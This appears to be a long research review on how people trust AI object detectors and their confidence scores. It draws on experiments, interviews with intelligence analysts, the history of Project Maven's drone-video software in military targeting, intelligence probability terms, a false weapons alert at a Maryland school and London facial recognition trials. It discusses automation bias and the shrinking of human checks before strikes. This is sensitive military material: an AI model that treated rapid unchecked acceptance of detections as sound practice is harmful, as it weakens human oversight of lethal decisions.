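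The ratings after each crossing were more one-sided. Participants trusted the car more when its confidence was high, and when it displayed a percentage instead of showing hesitation through its movement. The cars that displayed a percentage also braked smoothly, which may explain some or all of the second difference. The car stopped every time, even at 20% confidence, so the experiment cannot show whether people learned to match their trust to the car's real reliability.

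An operator's trust in a tool and trust in a particular detection should sometimes move in opposite directions. An analyst who sees "vehicle 0.30" beside a shadow has good reason to doubt that detection, but also to trust the tool more for showing that its confidence was low. One participant described a similar approach to the car, intending to cross at 90% and wait at 20%. A single trust rating after such a display combines the two judgements, so if the rating falls, researchers can't tell whether people trust the tool less or have correctly become more careful about its low-confidence detections.

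Some people will also expect more certainty than any detector can provide. One of Luo and colleagues' participants said that even 95% or 85% felt insecure when crossing the street. An analyst with the same attitude might check every box regardless of its score, in which case the display would save no time.

### Misleading scores

Confidence scores are often wrong after a change of weather, place or sensor, so it matters how inaccurate scores affect people. Jones, Trumbo and colleagues tested this at Sandia in another visual search task, reported in *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*. They compared appropriate scores, random scores, scores that were too high, scores that were too low, and no scores. Random scores probably harmed performance. The other kinds were probably better than no scores at keeping people accurate over time, and appropriate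 scores did not seem to help more than those that were too high or too low.

One explanation is that people mainly used the scores to decide which boxes to check first. Scores that are all too high can still rank the boxes correctly, while random scores lead people to check the wrong ones first.

The level of the score matters more when a display or an operator uses a fixed cutoff. In the earlier example of 100 boxes, 50 had an average score of 0.90, but only 35 of them were correct. If those boxes had green borders and the analyst accepted them without checking, 15 false detections would go into the report. If their scores were corrected to about 0.70, they would have yellow borders under the 80% rule, and the analyst would check them. The always-confident classifier in Meyers and colleagues' experiment had a similar fault, and participants who used it were more likely to describe checking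 every picture by hand.

### Lists of possible labels

A display can show the list of labels that conformal prediction produces, such as "truck or car", instead of a score. The operator does not have to interpret a probability, because a longer list means more doubt. But a list of two labels does not show which is more likely, and a long list may not help much.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal lists of possible labels with displays of the model's single best label or a fixed number of top labels in a large online experiment. On easy images, people who saw the conformal lists were no more accurate than people who saw the other displays, and were sometimes less accurate. The conformal lists, especially short ones, helped somewhat on images unlike those the model was trained on.

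An analyst would most want help with unfamiliar images, for instance after a tool moves from desert to snow, but the stated rate may no longer hold for those images. The lists could still be useful as suggestions, though the analyst would need to know that the rate was measured on desert images.

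## Interviews with intelligence professionals

Most participants in the experiments were students or online workers, and many of the tools were simulated. In interviews, intelligence staff described what happened when real tools failed or succeeded at work. They also described situations that experiments tend to leave out, such as a colleague misusing a tool's output. However, most of the tools they discussed did not use computer vision, which is the interviews' main weakness as evidence on that technology.

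### Asking about one event

Researchers who study trust in intelligence tools often use the critical incident technique, a method from the 1950s in which each participant describes one real event in detail. Dorton and Stanley, who compiled a collection of these accounts at MITRE, an American research organisation, published their interview questions. The interviewer asks the participant to think of an AI tool they really trust or do not trust, and of an event that made them gain or lose that trust. The participant describes the event, rates their trust before and after it on a ten-point scale, and explains what they have done differently since. Someone who lost trust also says what they wish they had known beforehand. The researchers then note what contributed to the change in trust in each account, such as errors or a lack of explanation.

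This method can uncover problems that nobody had thought to test for, but it cannot show how common they are because participants pick events that stood out. If a detector made a hundred minor mistakes and one that nearly sent a ship to battle stations, participants would probably describe only the serious one.

Dorton and Harper used the technique with people who had worked in naval intelligence and reported early results from nine stories. A research team recorded which of about a dozen factors appeared in each story. The table shows five of these factors.

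| Factor in the story | Trust gained (4 stories) | Trust lost (5 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people understood what the tool was doing and why | 3 | 5 |
| Whether the tool was useful for the job | 3 | 3 |
| Recommendation by other people | 2 | 0 |
| Errors or false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Whether people could predict what the tool would do | 0 | 0 |

All five people who lost trust described a lack of explanation. In one story, a ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a tool's navigation advice. In another, search and rescue planners could not find the errors in a tool's output because they did not understand the theory behind it. Some analysts trusted a tool despite its occasional errors because they understood its algorithms and knew why the errors occurred.

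Nine stories are too few to rank these factors. Even if errors had no connection with losing trust, all three stories that mention errors would be among the five about losing trust about 12% of the time. The recording method also exaggerates the contrast. Dorton and Harper suggest that when a tool makes few errors, people may call it useful or reliable instead of mentioning errors.

People can also be wrong about what affects their use of a tool. In research published by the National Intelligence University (2023), a US government university for intelligence staff, participants said they relied more on an AI's advice when it came with more explanation, but their reliance did not increase. Experienced professionals were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation they got, whichever level they chose. An analyst who says they lost trust in a tool because it lacked an explanation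 may be right, but an interview cannot establish the cause.

The full study, Dorton and Harper (2022), *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, covers 30 incidents from people across the American military and intelligence agencies. Explainability and performance were the most prominent factors in trust. Most incidents involved at least two factors, so it is harder to tell which of them changed the person's trust.

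Several publications draw on these same incidents. Of the 67 incidents in the MITRE collection, 29 came from earlier publications by Dorton and colleagues, 30 from a public database of AI failures, and only eight from new interviews, four of them with people in defence and intelligence. This line of research is therefore based on fewer than 40 recalled events in intelligence and defence.

None of the naval stories is about software that marks objects in video. The tools included a classifier for ship and aircraft tracks, signals intelligence tools, and geospatial tools, which can involve imagery but here included navigation advice. The clearest examples of vision tools in the MITRE collection come from the public database, such as a firearm detector in a school that could not distinguish guns from school supplies. Some of the intelligence tools may have analysed imagery, but Dorton and Stanley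 do not identify any as an object detector, and none of their examples involves flicker.

### Working around a tool's faults

Many users in the MITRE collection kept an imperfect tool and changed how they worked with it. Some signals-intelligence users let a tool detect things but not identify them. A signals collector in the naval sample, possibly describing the same tool, was happy to use it for tips because it picked up things a person might have missed. An analyst could use a vision tool in the same way, letting it mark a shape and then deciding whether the shape is a truck or a hay bale. A label that switches between "truck" and "car" would then matter much less than a detection box that vanishes.

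Some users accepted faults they could predict, and others accepted poor precision because they had too much data to search by hand. But one user of a different tool, which searched for and selected intelligence reports, stopped using it because it returned too many results, some of them irrelevant. This user may have been less tolerant because each unwanted report took time to read. Similarly, analysts might tolerate false detections in footage they could never have watched, but resent them in footage they were going to watch anyway.

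Other users tested a tool while they worked. One group changed a particular input to check that the output was correct, and a reviewer asked about this check so often that analysts began including it in their briefings. A video analyst could run a similar check by trying the detector on a clip known to contain a truck. This would also have reassured the users who thought a silent tool was broken. The raw data that other users demanded back let them check the tool continuously.

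After a team lost trust in one tool, it checked every line of data before running the software. Checks like these can use up the time a tool is meant to save. An agency that only counted how often people ran the software would have missed the problem.

Some people changed their trust without new evidence. Users who had not used a tool for a long time assumed that its developers had since fixed its earlier failures, so they risked trusting it too much. A more cautious drone pilot wanted to rebuild trust from scratch after any update to the flight software, even if many earlier flights had succeeded. The pilot's approach suits detectors better, since retraining can change which objects a detector misses.

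Users of one geospatial tool lost trust in it because they could not act on its output, even though they thought the output was correct. The tool coloured a map red, yellow and green, but the users realised they did not know whether red meant they should never enter an area or just be more alert there. A yellow border around a doubtful detection could cause the same confusion unless operators know what to do about it, such as zooming in before they report the object.

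### How colleagues affect trust

Experiments usually study one person and one tool, but intelligence staff work in teams. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) re-examined the 30 incidents and identified 27 cases in which other people's interactions with a tool affected the participant's trust in it.

| What affected the participant's trust | Cases |
|---|---|
| Whether users or experts had helped to develop the tool | 10 |
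| How other people had labelled or selected its data | 7 |
| Whether other people confirmed its output | 4 |
| Colleagues who could not recognise its errors | 2 |
| How colleagues used or misused its output | 2 |
| Technical support close at hand | 1 |
| No way to send feedback to the developers | 1 |

One participant said that the analysts who labelled the data for a classification tool could not answer "I don't know" or record how sure they were. Software trained on such labels gets no information about which examples the analysts found doubtful. If half of them would have called a blurred shape a truck and half a car, the training data may record only "truck". A user who knows this has good reason to question a high confidence score on a similar shape.

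Outside confirmation raised interviewees' trust in the AI. In one case, another intelligence team confirmed that a threat the AI had identified was in the area. In another, outside analysts thought the output must be wrong, but it proved to be right. Confirmation is most useful when it comes from different information, because a colleague who looks at the same box on the same blurred frame could easily make the same mistake as the detector.

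Misuse by colleagues damaged trust even when the tool had not changed. One tool was suitable only for quick estimates, but new users presented its results to their superiors as fact. Experienced analysts needed a month or longer to work out the actual answer, and when it differed from the estimate, they had to tell their colleagues to go back to their bosses and correct it. A detection could also be presented as fact if its confidence score appears on the analyst's screen but not in the report.

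The two cases about colleagues' skills arose because people had come to depend on the AI and no longer learned or kept up the knowledge needed to notice its errors. Similarly, in the Sandia letter experiments, people with a more reliable detector caught a smaller share of its misses. In the interviews, though, the loss of skill affected a whole team and seems to have built up over a long time.

Dorton acknowledges that some of these cases may not involve a separate kind of trust. Poor labelling usually makes a tool worse, so someone who distrusts a tool because of who labelled its data may just be judging its likely performance.

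### From a confidence score to a report

An analyst who accepts a detection often has to describe it to someone who has not seen the footage. Dorton and Harper point out that a commander would hardly trust an analyst who explained a finding by saying ".79". Intelligence agencies have their own rules for expressing uncertainty, and a detector's score does not fit them easily.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, requires analysts to express probabilities using a fixed list of terms, each of which stands for a range of percentages. "Likely", for example, means 55% to 80%. The list appears in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually known as *ICD 203*. British analysts use a similar list, the Probability Yardstick, which the UK Government sets out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).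 The table shows how the two lists describe the same probability.

| Probability | American term | British term |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 42% | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |
| 50% | Roughly even chance | None, because it falls between two ranges |
| 70% | Likely | Likely |
| 85% | Very likely | Highly likely |
| 97% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

If the analyst with the blinking box treats its score as a probability, a vehicle at 0.56 is "likely" on both the American and British lists. When the score drops to 0.48 in the next frame, the vehicle becomes a "roughly even chance" on the American list and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, although nothing on the ground has changed. A report should describe the evidence from the whole clip, so the analyst needs a judgement based on many frames rather than the latest score.

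A poorly calibrated score causes a larger error. When conditions changed, the Air Force's experimental targeting program was about 90% confident but right about 25% of the time. An analyst who converted its confidence into words would have written "very likely" where the test result supported "unlikely".

The word "confidence" also has a different meaning in these rules. According to the UK Government, probability is how likely a statement is to be true, while analytical confidence reflects "the soundness and stability of the foundations" of that estimate. Analysts rate analytical confidence as high, moderate or low. A detector's confidence score is closer to probability. A calibrated score of 0.9 from a tool tested on similar footage could support "highly likely" with high analytical confidence. The same score from a tool tested only in the desert and now used over snow would justify low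 analytical confidence. A reader who sees "the system identified a vehicle with high confidence" could easily mistake the detector's score for the analyst's rating.

The American rules on how analysts express confidence grew partly out of an intelligence failure. The National Intelligence University notes that the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, Congress required evaluations of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. In 2007, a directive instructed analysts to state their confidence in a judgement and explain the basis for it. Under the current directive, analysts should also identify causes of uncertainty, such as gaps in knowledge or old information. A score of 0.79 shown alone does not explain its basis or identify any causes of uncertainty.

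### Senior officials and uncertain AI

Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, studied what happens when AI-derived intelligence reaches senior officials. Two government intelligence bodies requested the study, which was carried out for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers conducted interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional election threat, using assessments based on the output of an invented classification system. The system was not specifically a vision tool.

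The officials examined the AI-derived intelligence much more closely than they usually would other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of a model that nobody could interpret, and they wanted other evidence to back it up. Only a minority asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained and tested the models. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant did not feel able to decide because they knew so little about AI.

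The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to work out their causes. They saw its output as a reason to investigate, but not as enough on its own to justify high-stakes action. This distinction between events and causes would suit most vision tools, which might detect that a vehicle has stopped beside a building but cannot determine why.

The interviews and the exercise produced different views on how much a report should reveal about the AI. Research participants generally thought that most final reports need only mention that AI was used, because the analyst has already accounted for its limits. One interviewee believed that a report that takes skill to interpret "has gone wrong". The senior officials, however, wanted a high level of assurance before acting. Hughes and colleagues recommend a plain-language assessment with technical details available on request, along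 with short expert briefings before major decisions.

They also propose a way to translate technical measurements into the standard terms. Analysts would start with figures such as error rates, or precision and recall at different thresholds, and with information about the training data's source. They would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency in the past, then combine those into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help them choose the probability term and the analytical confidence rating.

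A single rating is easy to pass on, but it can hide important differences. A tool that is always mediocre and one that is usually excellent but fails badly at night could get the same rating, although an analyst should use them very differently. The proposal also focuses on the model as a whole, so a clear detection and a doubtful one from the same tool could get the same rating unless the analyst adjusts it for each case. Hughes and colleagues do not report testing the scheme.

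The exercise was small, and the officials may have behaved more cautiously because researchers were watching. It also concerned strategic decisions by people who read finished reports, whereas an operator with seconds to judge a box on live video has no time to ask for a technical annex. But analysts have similar doubts about the tools themselves. The UK Government's *Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, a short booklet on testing technology in real workplaces, includes "How do I know whether this AI is any good?" among the questions raised by people in the field.

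### Users of a bird identification app

The most detailed interviews about a working vision tool come from outside intelligence work. In *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a free phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The users ranged from beginners to experienced birdwatchers. Most thought the app was right at least nine times out of ten, and they also trusted it because of the reputation of its developer, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology.

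Users nevertheless checked the app's answers. Some doubted it more when it named a species that was rare in the area, as the ideal operator in signal detection theory would. Others were more sceptical about birds that even experts find hard to tell apart, such as small brown ones. Users also compared their photographs with reference pictures, looked for a bird that the app had identified by its song, or asked more experienced birdwatchers. A few rejected any answer they could not confirm.

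A survey that asked these users only whether they trusted the app would have missed all of this. An analyst may likewise express strong trust in a detector and still check every detection that could lead to a strike. This checking is not a sign of distrust, and an agency that tried to eliminate it to increase "trust" could make decisions worse.

Beginners were less able to check the app's identifications. One said the app was perfect as far as they knew, but that they did not know enough to recognise a mistake. Intelligence analysts usually know their subject better, but an analyst who has just moved from desert footage to a crowded port may be closer to a beginner. Checking is also harder for analysts than for many birdwatchers, who can often wait for the bird to come into view.

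Whether people were willing to use the app at all depended on the stakes. None described deciding against it in everyday use, where a wrong answer does little harm. Kim and colleagues then asked whether they would recommend it to a vet who needed to identify a sick bird before treating it. Some thought it was worth trying, with further checks. Others doubted that it could help, and one pointed out that the developers had probably not trained it on sick birds. The same doubt applies to a detector used on new terrain.

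*Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a companion paper based on the same interviews, covers what users wanted to know about the app. Eight of the 20 wanted it to show its confidence so they could better judge when to trust an answer, and one of the eight asked for a percentage. Another participant wanted the app to indicate that a match might not be exact, or to give a more general answer, such as that the bird belongs to the wren family. A vision tool could similarly label an object "vehicle" when it is unsure whether the object is a truck. Participants made these requests before the researchers showed them any sample explanations, so the samples cannot have prompted the requests. The requests are evidence only of demand, since experiments have found that displaying confidence does not always improve decisions.

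Kim and colleagues interviewed only active users, and note that former users and people who had never used the app might have answered differently. The critical incident interviews include some people who gave up a tool, but the interviewers began by asking about a technology the participant works with. Neither set of interviews would include an analyst who saw a flickering display in a demonstration and decided not to install the software.

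## The record of deployed systems

Interview studies rarely include analysts who tried a vision tool and gave it up. Project Maven, the US military's programme for analysing drone video with AI, had such users early on, when special operators disconnected its first version. By 2026, every American combatant command (a headquarters that directs operations in one region or field) was using software that came out of the programme.

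Most public information about users' reactions comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published the book *Project Maven* in 2026. She interviewed many of the people involved, including Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the programme from 2017 to 2021. Reviews of the book and interviews with Manson repeat her reporting, so they are not independent sources. Accounts published at the time relied heavily on officers who ran the programme or commanded its users, and who had reasons to present it favourably.

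### The first version in Somalia

Maven's software drew boxes around people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. The Pentagon wanted it in the field before the end of 2017, and the team took it to Somalia, partly because a failure there would cause less trouble. Kraus (2026) reviews Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* and quotes Manson's remark that the disconnected software "may as well have been in a closet".

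Analysts disliked the Project Maven software and soon stopped using it, partly because its detections flickered. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that the software assessed each frame separately, so its marks went on and off, which was "very distracting to the operators". The software was also "picking up everything".

This account is evidence that flicker put off working analysts, and it is consistent with measurements of detectors. But Manson was relaying the analysts' reactions years later, and the software had other faults. It fitted badly into the military's older computer systems. It also labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book. Such mislabelling would have been a good reason to disconnect the software even if the boxes had been steady, so the case cannot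 show how much of the disuse was due to flicker.

Manson told The Verge, in *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), that users did not believe in the AI and found the displays distracting. Smoothing the boxes might have fixed the distraction without making users believe in the AI. A blinking box takes attention from the rest of the picture, so it can drive away even someone who thinks the detections are mostly right.

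The Maven team responded by sending someone who understood drone video analysis to work alongside the analysts. This specialist helped the analysts with their ordinary work, encouraged them to try the software again and adjusted how it displayed detections. One question was whether to mark a person in the video with a box or a solid blob. A blob might cover an object on the person's shoulder, possibly a weapon, that a box would leave visible.

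The analysts changed their minds about Maven after a live raid in which the software found a person hiding in bushes whom the screeners had missed. Even the person promoting Maven to them had expected it never to work. It continued to perform poorly in general, and Manson calls it "extremely shonky for years after that". The analysts' change of mind was still reasonable, because overlooking an armed person near a raid could get people killed.

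Such stories are a selective record, however. Nobody has published how often the screeners saw a person whom the software missed. Another of Maven's best-known successes is the case of a farmer or shepherd whom people took 40 seconds to notice before a planned strike. *Point, click, destroy* reports that an analyst noticed the man, and that the software found him in less than a second when the team tested it on the same video. On that account, people prevented the strike without the software, and the case shows only how it might have helped.

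### Eighty per cent right and more than half wrong

The first public figures were much more favourable than Manson's account. In December 2017, Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* reported on a trial with video from ScanEagle, a small drone. The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and several updates. But Kraus, summarising the book, writes that early detections were wrong more than half the time.

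A third account is Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War* (2020), co-written by the general who then headed US Special Operations Command. It reports many false detections in early use and a detection accuracy of only around 50%. The article was written by strong supporters of Maven, who had little reason to make the software look worse than it was.

The 80% figure and the figure of more than half wrong could both be true of the same software on the same day. Suppose 100 people and vehicles appear in the video. The software marks and labels 80 of them correctly, but also draws 120 boxes around rocks, shadows and trees. Its recall, the share of real objects it identified, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 80 out of 200, or 40%, so more than half of its boxes are wrong. Government Executive does not define its measure, and the 80% might instead be the share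 of the real objects it found that received the right label, which would leave out both misses and false alarms.

The figures may also come from different times. The 80% figure came after six rounds of adjustment to one location, and performance could have dropped again when the software moved elsewhere. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said at the time that scenes in the field differed from the training video, with more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals.

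The location of the first trial is unclear. Government Executive placed it at an undisclosed site in the Middle East and described six refinements in about eight days. In May 2018, C4ISRNET quoted Maven's deputy chief, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, as saying that the first algorithm went to Africa Command, where staff retrained it six times in five days. The two articles may describe the same deployment, in which case the 80% figure and the disconnected software in Somalia could belong to the same episode.

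Reports of users' opinions also conflict. In the month of the first deployment, Allen (2017) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Maven was receiving "strong praise" from military intelligence users. According to Modern War Institute, the first naval special operations teams were not immediately impressed by the algorithms but said they could see potential. Someone could honestly report the comment about potential as praise. Allen may also have heard about different users, since a staff analyst sorting video and a special operator following a raid want different things from a detector.

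Those early users wanted alerts about activity next to the area an analyst was watching, and software that kept following an object once it had found one. Both requests concern places or moments that a person is likely to miss. A detector that monitors the area just outside an analyst's view adds more than one that marks things the analyst can already see, and its false alarms cover less of the picture.

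### Retraining and the confidence slider

Floyd described two features that gave operators some control over the software. The first was a button marked "train AI". If the software mistook a palm tree for a person, the analyst pressed the button, which saved the video frames before and after the error. Staff elsewhere relabelled the frames, the developer retrained the algorithm, and a new version could reach the field in about a day.

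In the laboratory, people who corrected a face detector's boxes became more critical of its progress, but the detector never improved in response. Maven's users could see their corrections take effect, which might have given them a reason to persist. The evidence for this is thin, since nobody published measurements of trust before and after retraining. The Modern War Institute also says early attempts to retrain the algorithms at remote bases had many shortcomings.

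The second feature was a slider for the confidence threshold. Floyd said that some operators might want to see only detections at 80% confidence or more, while others might go down to 20% to find things a person would not normally notice. The software had already found such things "a couple of times" in the field. This is a rare description of operators using a deployed intelligence tool's confidence scores. It does not establish whether the scores were calibrated, so detections scored at 80% may have been correct much less than 80% of the time.

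Moving the slider either way would also have steadied a box whose score hovered near the threshold, but a lower threshold would have produced more false alarms and a higher one more misses. The early complaint that the software was "picking up everything" suggests that a low threshold would have been hard to tolerate.

Retraining solved the problem for one place at a time. The table collects the figures that have become public.

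| Where and when | Reported figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, December 2017 | About 60%, then around 80%, of objects identified correctly | Government Executive |
| First special operations units | Detections around 50% accurate | Modern War Institute |
| Early use, as described in the book | Detections wrong more than half the time | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success rate | *Point, click, destroy* |
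| Philippines | 30% success rate | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores of 10% to 30% | The Wire China |

The figures are defined differently, so they show only roughly how performance changed, but the drop in the Philippines is too large to ignore. The algorithms had learned to find people and vehicles against dusty yellow ground, and the background in the Philippines was thick green jungle. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell whether a tank had lost its turret. Bateman and Manson (2026) report in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* that staff collected satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight. Performance recovered after a delay.

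An operator's good experience with the software in Afghanistan was a poor reason to rely on it in the first weeks in Ukraine. An Air Force program tested in 2021 failed in a similar way when conditions changed.

Even after retraining, and long after it reached Ukraine, Maven produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, a search of 25 square kilometres would produce about 250. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many real targets were there and how quickly operators could dismiss the false detections, and neither number is public.

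The team also had no measurements of how well people did the same job, so it struggled to judge whether the software was better. Its members argued that the comparison was unfair anyway, since the software could search far more ground than any analyst and pass its detections to a person to check. That is a sensible way to use a detector, but it leaves open how many targets a given number of analysts would have found with the same footage and time.

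### From disuse to "Accept. Accept. Accept."

At first, users saw Maven's detections inside whatever program they already used to watch drone video. From 2018, Cukor worked with several organisations on a dedicated display. Palantir built what became Maven Smart System, a digital map that combines detections with other intelligence. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find possible targets, officially called "points of interest", which it passed to Ukrainian forces. It passed on 267 of them on the busiest day.

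CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) reports that Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. The report estimates about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026, the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget.

These numbers measure use of the platform rather than trust in its detections. By 2024, one command's version drew on 179 sources of data, and computer vision was only a part of them. Someone may log in every day to see where friendly forces are and never look at a detection box on a video. Modern War Institute reports that the head of Special Operations Command told deployed units to experiment relentlessly with the new tools, so some early use followed orders as well as users' own opinions of them.

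Some users had a low opinion of a system they relied on. Manson told the radio programme Fresh Air (2026) that a senior commander using Maven Smart System in 2023 graded it C-plus. Several members of the military told Manson they would switch if something better came along. In the early months of the war in Ukraine, the system often took eight seconds to load information because data was crossing the Atlantic as many as four times. People kept using it because it gathered scattered intelligence in one place. A survey of trust in its detections might have predicted much less use.

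In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from the book, Manson writes that Cukor believed putting AI on the battlefield before it was reliable was the only way to improve it and build fighters' trust. In Somalia, field use did expose faults that developers could correct, which supports his argument about improvement. But it initially destroyed trust, and the team then had to send skilled people to win users back.

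According to GZERO Media (2026), an Army officer who selected targets for artillery was sceptical of the software at first but later changed their mind. The officer described agreeing with its conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer could see little information about why the software had flagged each target.

Earned trust is plausibly part of the explanation. The officer changed their mind after using the system, and developers had improved the algorithms in the meantime. Other software or people could have removed the obvious mistakes before the detections reached the officer, so many of them may have been correct. If nearly all were, accepting them quickly would be efficient.

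Time pressure is an equally plausible explanation. Manson argues that targeting now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to check detections against other information. An officer with a long queue of possible targets and no explanation for any of them has little to examine, so even a careful officer might click about as fast as a careless one. Pressure and trust can also reinforce each other. Someone with no time to check finds few errors and so has less reason to doubt the software.

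Telling the two apart would require a record of how many wrong detections the officer accepted, and whether that number fell when the officer had more time. No such record is public. The acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish them, just as a low rate doesn't prove distrust.

An accepted detection is a proposal, and American commanders still make the final decision to strike. Quick acceptance does little harm if the later checks are thorough, but the number of checks has fallen. According to The Verge, people in the 18th Airborne Corps once carried out six steps: assessing the approach, assessing the data, deciding to act, communicating the decision, firing and reporting the result. With Maven, they are needed for only two, the decision and the action. The officer who accepts a detection and the commander who acts on it may each assume that the other has examined it closely.

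CSIS is more favourable and says the system can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. It cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. But showing that a small team can handle targets as fast as a large one does not establish that rigour was maintained, because it does not show how many of those targets were correct.

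This argument became more urgent in 2026, when a missile hit a girls' school on the first day of the war with Iran and killed more than 150 people. Neither of the sources that describe the strike attributes it to a mistaken detection. A preliminary American military investigation found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause, and Fresh Air reported in March that the role of AI, if any, was unconfirmed. The site had once been part of a naval base, but by the time of the strike it was listed online as a school, and playgrounds were visible in satellite images. However the target was first selected, the case raises the question of whether people had the time and the means to check it against other information.

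Maven's history therefore suggests several reasons why its use grew, but doesn't show which mattered most. Between 2017 and 2026, the algorithms, the display, the training, the orders and the wars all changed, often at the same time. No comparable unit kept the old software while another received the steadier or more accurate one. The programme's budget is classified, and Kraus notes that it has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, so outsiders mostly learn what participants choose to tell them.

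### Current practice in imagery analysis

The American intelligence system as a whole has not accepted computer vision quickly. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over Maven's computer vision work in 2022. Pierson (2026), the NGA's former director for analysis, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that, as of January 2026, analysts in intelligence and defence organisations still scan imagery, identify objects and assess changes by hand.

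Pierson blames institutions more than technology. Analysts are personally responsible for judgements that may lead to military action, but they have little official guidance on how to handle a confidence score or describe a machine's uncertainty in a report. Without that guidance, organisations fall back on manual review. Pierson calls this "risk management embedded in tradecraft" and expects it to last until the guidance changes.

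The special operators in Somalia rejected a display that distracted them and made obvious mistakes. An NGA analyst, by contrast, might redo the work of a steady and fairly accurate detector by hand, because the analyst will have to answer for the result and cannot defend it by citing a score. Better smoothing would not help that analyst, but it might help to have a rule stating which detections need a second look and how to report the rest.

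The level of detail needed also depends on the task. Pierson points out that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank or a truck, while someone choosing a target may have to distinguish a T-72 tank from a T-90. A detector could be good enough for the first task and dangerous for the second, and a single measure of whether an agency "trusts" it would hide that difference.

Pierson wants machines to do the first search by default, with people scanning by hand only when they can justify it. This would save much labour, but it would also remove the main chance of noticing what the detector missed. In laboratory searches, people overlooked more of a detector's misses as it became more reliable, and under Pierson's proposal many searchers would never see the footage. Pierson considers the technology mature, but the success rate of some algorithms fell to 30% in a new landscape.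 Calling the technology mature is hard to justify unless an agency retests the algorithms whenever the landscape changes.

Parts of the agency already automate more than Pierson's description suggests. Manson told The Verge that the NGA produces some intelligence reports without any human involvement. Both accounts can be true, since the agency may automate some routine reports while its analysts check other imagery themselves. Readers would need to know whether a report was fully automated, because no operator would have been there to reject a false detection.

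The display is better documented than the information users get about its reliability. CSIS describes a yellow box appearing around potential targets in live satellite or drone video, which a person then reviews in a step it calls quick and straightforward. CSIS does not mention a confidence score or any sign of how stable the detection has been. The box could therefore look the same around a clear tank as around a doubtful shape, at least in the public demonstrations.

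### A cancelled alert at a Maryland school

Civil cases can be easier to follow because schools and police forces have to explain their actions publicly. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a weapons detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps. The system, made by Omnilert, searches security-camera video for guns and sends possible sightings to human reviewers.

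Omnilert said that its staff reviewed the image, thought it resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school district's safety team. That team found no weapon and cancelled the alert, according to the principal's letter to families. But the principal, who had not realised that the alert had been cancelled, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The county police said their officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched the student, and found nothing.

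The detector raised a false alarm, and the first reviewers accepted it. The second reviewers did their job and rejected it, but the rejection did not reach everyone who had received the alert, so the student was still handcuffed. Omnilert said afterwards that its system had worked as intended, which was true in the narrow sense that it passed a possible weapon to people for judgement.

A more accurate detector would have prevented this incident, but so would a cancellation that went to every recipient and replaced the original alert on their screens. The call to the police also omitted the uncertainty. It reported a person with a weapon, when software had flagged an object and reviewers had seen no gun.

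The system's error rate can't be calculated from one incident. Judging the system would require knowing how many alerts it raised, how many of those were cancelled by reviewers, and how many real guns it missed. Guns are so rare on school grounds that even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms, and staff who dismissed them all year would have to stay ready for a real one.

### Live facial recognition in London

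Police use of live facial recognition has produced better counts. Software compares each face that passes a camera with a watchlist of wanted people and raises an alert when two faces are similar enough. An operator then compares the pictures, and officers on the street decide whether to stop the person. Matching faces differs from finding a vehicle in a field, but the operator's choice to accept or reject an alert is much the same.

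Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London Metropolitan Police's trials in 2018 and 2019 and published an independent report on them in 2019. They could analyse 42 alerts.

| What happened to the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Operators judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
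| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

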